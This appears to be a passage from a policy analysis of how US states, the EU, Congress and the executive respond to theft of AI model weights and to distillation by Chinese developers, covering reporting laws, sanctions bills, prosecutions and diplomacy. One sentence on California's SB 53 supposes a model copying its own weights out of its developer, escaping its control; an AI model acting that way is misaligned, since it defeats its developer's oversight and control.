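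These pressures don't depend on who the thief was, but a company can choose the account of the thief that suits it. Blaming a lone hacker makes a breach sound minor and gives executives a reason not to call the government. Blaming a foreign state makes poor security look more forgivable, because few companies could have kept a state out. If executives have to decide whether a state was behind the theft before they decide on disclosure, even honest executives have an interest in the answer.

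Companies generally stay silent about thefts unless customers' data is stolen, because customers expect to be told. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2023. The material that mattered most to its rivals belonged only to OpenAI, so no outsider expected to be told.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer whose best model was stolen by a rival or a foreign government would not have to report the theft under that heading if nobody was hurt.

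The bill sets a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies, but only for a critical safety incident that also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this does not cover a stolen model that might soon kill someone but has not yet hurt anyone. The bill also covers some losses of more than $1 billion, including losses of intangible property, but only where the model itself does something such as escaping its developer's control. It might therefore cover such a loss if a model copied its own weights out of the company, but not if an engineer copied them.

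New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 counted theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor then negotiated amendments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, instead uses California's wording about death or bodily injury. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

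Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the exfiltration of weights. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

American securities law, by contrast, is meant to inform investors. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to publicly disclose any cybersecurity incident that it judges material. A theft that matters a great deal to a country may therefore not have to be disclosed if it has little effect on the company's accounts that year.

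| Rule | Must a company report stolen weights? | To whom | How fast | Does the sponsor matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the theft results in death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if the theft results in death or injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | No |
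| EU code of practice | Yes, if the breach is serious and the company has signed | The EU's AI Office | 5 days | No |
| US securities rule | Only if the theft is material and the company is listed | The public | Four business days after the company judges it material | Indirectly |

Who sponsored a theft can matter under the securities rule because the US attorney general may delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. A company watching a foreign intelligence service is more likely to get that delay than one whose engineer has left for a competitor, but it has to involve the government first.

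None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report a breach like the one in 2023. The hacker took discussions of designs rather than weights, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI was not publicly traded. The American state laws don't treat the theft of algorithmic insights as an incident.

California law gives companies a way to bind themselves to report thefts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. If a company promised in its framework to report every theft of weights, hiding one would break the law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of these companies, so embarrassment would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

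Employees who object to a cover-up have limited legal protection. California law protects staff responsible for handling these risks if they report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who merely thought the FBI should know about a stolen training method might not qualify.

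### What Khanna asked the companies

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defenses. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity by doing the same. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine-translated Reuters report, describes the letters.

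He was right to ask about both, but his question leaves a company to decide which intruders count as hostile actors. OpenAI's executives believed the 2023 hacker was a private individual, so they might not have counted him. A company might also leave out an engineer who copied files before leaving for a rival. Asking about every case of unauthorised access, and separately about any suspected sponsor, would have left less room for interpretation.

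None of the five companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, and none appears to have published a reply to Khanna since. They may have answered him privately, and they have a reasonable objection to publishing more, since a list of failed attempts would show attackers which methods a company can detect. Only Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had listed shares at the time, so the securities rule did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

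Senators had asked AI companies similar questions in a letter dated 30 April, with answers due by 26 May (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They asked about vetting, insider threats and whether the companies could robustly secure their weights. According to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*, the senators also asked how each company alerts the government to a security threat. That question may be the most useful, because a company can answer it without revealing any incidents.

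When Khanna wrote, his party was in the minority and he could not compel an answer. Democrats won the House in November and could issue subpoenas from January. Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Even with subpoenas, Congress would learn about thefts months or years late, through a process that tends to end in public hearings.

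### Reporting before anyone knows who did it

A confidential channel would remove much of the conflict. The company would tell a government office about unauthorised access within a few days, and add the thief's identity later if it became known. A spy would get no warning, and the company could still take an employee to court.

Being fairly sure that the thief is an opportunist is a poor reason to delay reporting the theft. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an intruder is working alone and a 10 per cent chance that a state is directing the theft, which would make it 100 times as harmful. If a lone intruder's theft counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.9 from the lone intruder and 10 from the state, so state-directed theft accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total.

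*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where AI companies could report security breaches, accidents and dangerous capabilities. A voluntary hub would be easier to set up and would help companies that want to report but don't know whom to contact. It would not have changed much in 2023, when OpenAI could have called the FBI and decided not to.

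A legal duty to report a theft would need a different trigger from the one in the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make unauthorised access to model weights reportable even without proof of harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its future is uncertain. In November 2026 its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to widen incident reporting, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

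Most of the rest of the reporting system already exists. California and New York ask for the date of an incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither asks who did it, and both accept corrections later. New York's deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot put off its report until the investigation is finished. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests.

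A report of stolen weights would be more useful if it went straight to the FBI, with a copy to the state. California's emergency-services agency and New York's financial regulator have no particular skill at recognising a foreign intelligence operation. California's agency may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, and New York's regulator has similar discretion.

Companies also have reason to worry that the reports will be stolen. Together, the reports would reveal the weaknesses of every frontier developer, and hackers have already stolen the government's own security-clearance files. The office should therefore hold few technical details and keep them on an isolated system. Companies may also fear that a regulator will use a report against them. Congress could promise that no fine would be based on a prompt report, though the promise should not protect a company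 that had lied about its security.

An early report could also hurt innocent employees. A company that has just found a strange download from a Chinese engineer's account may be tempted to name her, but a criminal may have stolen her password. The first report should describe the account, the files and the route they took, and leave out nationality unless separate evidence shows that it matters.

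Such a channel needs a reporting threshold, because large companies receive malicious emails all day and an office that had to read about each one would miss the serious cases. Confirmed access to weights is a workable threshold. For research ideas, a company could report only thefts from the compartments it has already marked as most sensitive, since it couldn't report every conversation in which an engineer revealed too much.

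Secrecy reduces deterrence somewhat, because employees can't be deterred by cases they never hear about. Published totals would restore a little of it. California must publish anonymised figures every year from 2027, and New York from 2028, but under the current trigger a theft of weights will almost never appear in them. If the states counted all confirmed thefts, and recorded the sponsor when investigators eventually identified one, the figures would begin to show how often spies steal from AI companies and how often the companies' own staff do.

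## Prosecution, sanctions and diplomacy

A government responding to a theft has to know more about the thief than a company does when it sets security rules, because prosecution, sanctions and diplomatic complaints each work on different people. A company can limit what its staff download without knowing who else might be paying them.

### Whom prosecutors and courts can reach

Prosecution works best on employees who intend to stay in the United States. Anthony Levandowski and Linwei Ding were prosecuted in American courts, while Weibao Wang flew to Guangzhou on the night agents searched his home. Intelligence officers rarely travel to places where the United States can have them arrested. Yanjun Xu did so only because a cooperating engineer drew him to Belgium. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, and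 none has stood trial. Such charges can show other victims how the hackers work and make the officers wary of foreign travel, but the army can assign the hacking to other people.

Prosecutors have also struggled with firms that receive stolen secrets, as the acquittal of Fujian Jinhua showed. Distillation would be even harder to prosecute. In April 2026 the House committee on China recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can stop large, coordinated campaigns. A distiller collects answers that the victim sells to its customers, so a prosecutor would probably have to build the case on the false accounts used to collect them. Even then, most of the engineers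 who ran the campaign would be in China.

A lawsuit can reach a firm that does business in the country where the victim sues. Xpeng's American subsidiary had to give Tesla thousands of pages of documents, and OpenAI agreed to have its employees' devices copied. But a Chinese developer with no American office, customers or bank account could ignore the court.

### What Washington has done about distillation

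On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, PBS (2026) reported. He promised to help developers detect extraction and share clues with one another, and to look for ways to hold the culprits to account. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major American response.

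Kratsios named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that he issued the memo three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The summit may have been a reason for caution.

Congress was considering a stronger measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by the Republican Bill Huizenga, would give the Secretary of State 180 days to identify foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from closed American models, anyone who had sold them false accounts, and any government agencies that had materially helped. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the government would publish a list of the attackers. The government could then put them on the Entity List or impose blocking sanctions,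 which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it.

The bill as introduced defines an attack by what the foreign company did, such as using false credentials or getting around geographic restrictions in order to train another model, so officials would not have to prove that Beijing ordered it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, the day before the memo, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* recorded that the vote was 43 to 0, but that a week later neither chamber had passed the bill. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

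Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August. It would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against foreign distillers, according to Hagerty's office (*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026).

The administration raised the matter with China at the July talks in Chengdu. China defended distillation as standard practice, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It offered to act against theft but made no concrete commitment. China gave up little by making the offer, because the two governments have not agreed on when distillation becomes theft.

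On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, The Straits Times reported.

The government does not appear to have carried out that threat against any AI company. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. Sanctions later that month concerned Ding's thefts from Google. In November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the list amid allegations about restricted chips. Z.AI, one of the six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused in September, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but for allegedly helping China's military.

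### Model theft and the year-end defense bill

Supporters of the BLADE Act hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December lawmakers were circulating language from the act alongside three bills on chips. Three days later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the three chip bills, but she did not mention the BLADE Act. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the defense bill could still include a measure on distillation.

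The three chip bills could make stolen weights harder to use at scale, but as Eastland describes them, none would penalise a company for stealing. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

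| Measure | What it offers against distillation | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kratsios memo | Information for AI companies and a promise to explore penalties | In force since 23 April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | A public list of attackers, with possible sanctions | Passed a House committee in April, no floor vote reported |
| BLADE Act | Public exposure, export controls and sanctions | Introduced in the Senate on 5 August |
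| Year-end defense bill | Chip controls, with no distillation measure reported | Final text not yet public on 4 December |

### When a threat of sanctions can work

Sanctions are a suitable tool against firms that need foreign chips, customers or money. Jinhua's factory stalled when it could no longer buy equipment, and some AI developers are similarly exposed. Moonshot's major releases come about six months apart. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the company who said the gap could grow to more than a year without overseas computing power.

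A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may soon test this. Some operators of overseas data centres must get American permission by 17 February 2027 to keep supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. But the rule covers these companies whether or not they have ever distilled an American model, so a company can't escape it by stopping distillation.

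A threat changes a firm's behaviour only if good behaviour lowers the risk of punishment by enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillation saves a developer $50 million and that losing its chips would cost $500 million. If the developer sees a 30 per cent chance of losing them when it distils and a 5 per cent chance when it doesn't, distilling adds $125 million to its expected losses, more than it saves, and it should stop. If the chance when it doesn't distil is instead 25 per cent, distilling adds only $25 million, and the developer still gains by doing it.

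American policy has sent Chinese developers mixed signals about whether distillation affects their access to chips. Licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba, one of the companies that three American agencies accused of distillation four months later. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling that type of chip. Still, Alibaba had little reason to conclude that its access to chips depended on how it trained its models.

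Chip limits also make distillation more attractive to a developer that is short of computing power, though distillation can't fully replace the missing chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind the major releases. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends supplementing the Kratsios memo with policy on how distillation relates to chip access. One way to do this would be to make some chip licences depend on a company's conduct, so that a developer could lose access to chips for misconduct.

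The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which Joe Biden signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreign people and firms that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant trade secret thefts that threaten American security or the economy. It does not require a foreign government to be involved, so it can be used against a rival firm as well as a state-backed one. Presidents have rarely used it publicly. The first case appears to have come in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defense contractor.

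The Act probably fits stolen weights better than distillation, because a company would struggle to argue that answers it sells to customers are secret. Delay is another problem. The October sanctions over Ding's thefts came nearly three years after Google discovered his Chinese company, by which time many training methods would be out of date. The House bill would be faster, but even if it became law on 31 December, the first report to Congress would not be due until late July 2027. By then Moonshot could have finished another major release at its usual pace.

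### What happened after the 2015 agreement

Diplomacy can work if the other government is able to restrain the thieves and has a reason to. The agreement Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015 relied on both conditions. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. American officials had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies in the weeks before.

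The security company FireEye published the best-known study of the results in 2016. It tracked 72 groups that it suspected were based in China or otherwise served Chinese state interests. The number of networks they broke into fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it. The charges against the five army officers and Xi's reorganisation of the army may also have contributed. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some hackers may have become harder to find.

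After this improvement, American officials accused China in late 2018 of breaking the agreement, and that December prosecutors charged two hackers who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security.

This record modestly supports the idea that Beijing can restrain hackers who work for it, at least for a while and under threat of sanctions. It gives little reason to expect such an agreement to stop insiders. The agreement covered only theft by computer intrusion, and an engineer who copies files to get a better job acts independently of Beijing.

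Distillation may respond better to diplomacy than ordinary insider theft would. Chinese AI developers depend on their regulators' goodwill and have already asked the industry regulator what counts as ordinary use of foreign models. If Beijing banned the use of false accounts, many of them would probably comply, even though Beijing never told them to use such accounts. But Beijing would need a reason to impose a ban, because cheap models serve its industrial policy. The United States might give it one by offering to ease some restrictions in return.

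### Helping companies against intelligence services

Counterintelligence help is the most promising response to a spy agency, because lawsuits can't stop it and it may accept the loss of an employee or a front company. The FBI, not GE, uncovered Xu's operation.

Officials have offered AI companies several kinds of help, though much of it concerns distillation. Kratsios's memo committed the government to sharing intelligence with them. According to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*, the Act would, within 210 days, set up a voluntary, confidential channel to the Commerce Department and a public guide to stopping extraction. The bill would protect companies' identities unless they agreed to disclosure, which would probably make them more willing to use the channel. But the Commerce Department is mainly useful for export controls, so a company that suspects that an employee has been recruited needs the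 FBI.

Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, might help diplomats as well as companies. Two House members, one from each party, proposed it on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing such attacks. An agreed American definition would make it harder for Chinese officials to promise action against theft without saying what they mean by theft. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* points out that the bill sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they are developed, but none for developing them.

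### Objections from China and from American critics

Many in China see the campaign against distillation as an excuse. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Kratsios memo as part of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about Chinese AI, especially open-source models. China's Commerce Ministry made a related complaint in its response to the September advisory.

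A developer that uses thousands of false accounts to distill a model is deceiving the company that runs it, whatever the US government's motives are for objecting. Suspicion about those motives is understandable, because the government restricted China's access to chips before it said much about distillation, and would probably keep doing so if distillation stopped.

The strongest objection in the United States is that sanctions on Chinese start-ups would protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition. All three worry that imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers, and the start-ups offer nearly free models that Americans can use too. The three companies also supply much of the evidence against the start-ups. The accusations may still be true, but this is a good reason for someone independent to examine the logs before the government imposes a penalty.

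As introduced, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would also let companies decide part of what counts as an attack, because breaking terms of service that forbid training on a model's output could by itself qualify. Any foreign person who conducts such an attack would fall under the bill's definition of an "entity of concern", so a start-up in Paris could qualify, while an American start-up that did the same thing would not. A narrower bill could cover only cases involving false credentials or evasion of a ban, which are harder to confuse with an ordinary contract dispute.

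The bill could also cause trouble for researchers. Officials could infer a user's purpose from the volume and pattern of their queries, and a foreign university that tests models in bulk can have query patterns similar to a distiller's. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale extraction but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

Sanctions may also become less effective the more they are used. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the chip bills will similarly help Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. His argument also applies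 to Bessent's threat, which would weaken if Chinese developers found other suppliers. That has not happened yet, and analysts cited by Lin expect Huawei to fill only part of the gap by 2027.

### The cost of choosing the wrong tool

If the US government treats a firm's conduct as Chinese state policy, it may start a dispute with China without changing what the firm does. If it answered MiniMax's copying with tariffs on Chinese goods, for example, MiniMax would still save money by copying, and China could retaliate against American exporters that have nothing to do with AI. Chinese officials might also become less willing to restrain developers, since doing so would look like admitting that the state had been directing those developers.

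If an intelligence service steals through an employee and the government prosecutes only the employee, the service loses one source, learns which of its methods failed, and remains free to try again. An American court sent Ahmad Abouammo to prison for passing on Twitter users' details, for example, but his sentence did not affect the Saudi officials who wanted the information.

When officials don't know who was behind a theft, they can start with what they can prove about the people and firms involved. An engineer who copied files can go on trial, and a firm that used false accounts can lose access to American chips, even if no one has established what Beijing knew. If evidence of a government's role turns up later, the United States can add diplomatic penalties. Withdrawing a mistaken public accusation against China's leaders would be much harder.

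That approach is weakest against an intelligence service that steals weights for its own use, because the service may have no commercial partner to sanction and no employee within reach of a court. The United States would then have to confront the government responsible, or use what it had learned to help other companies keep the service out.
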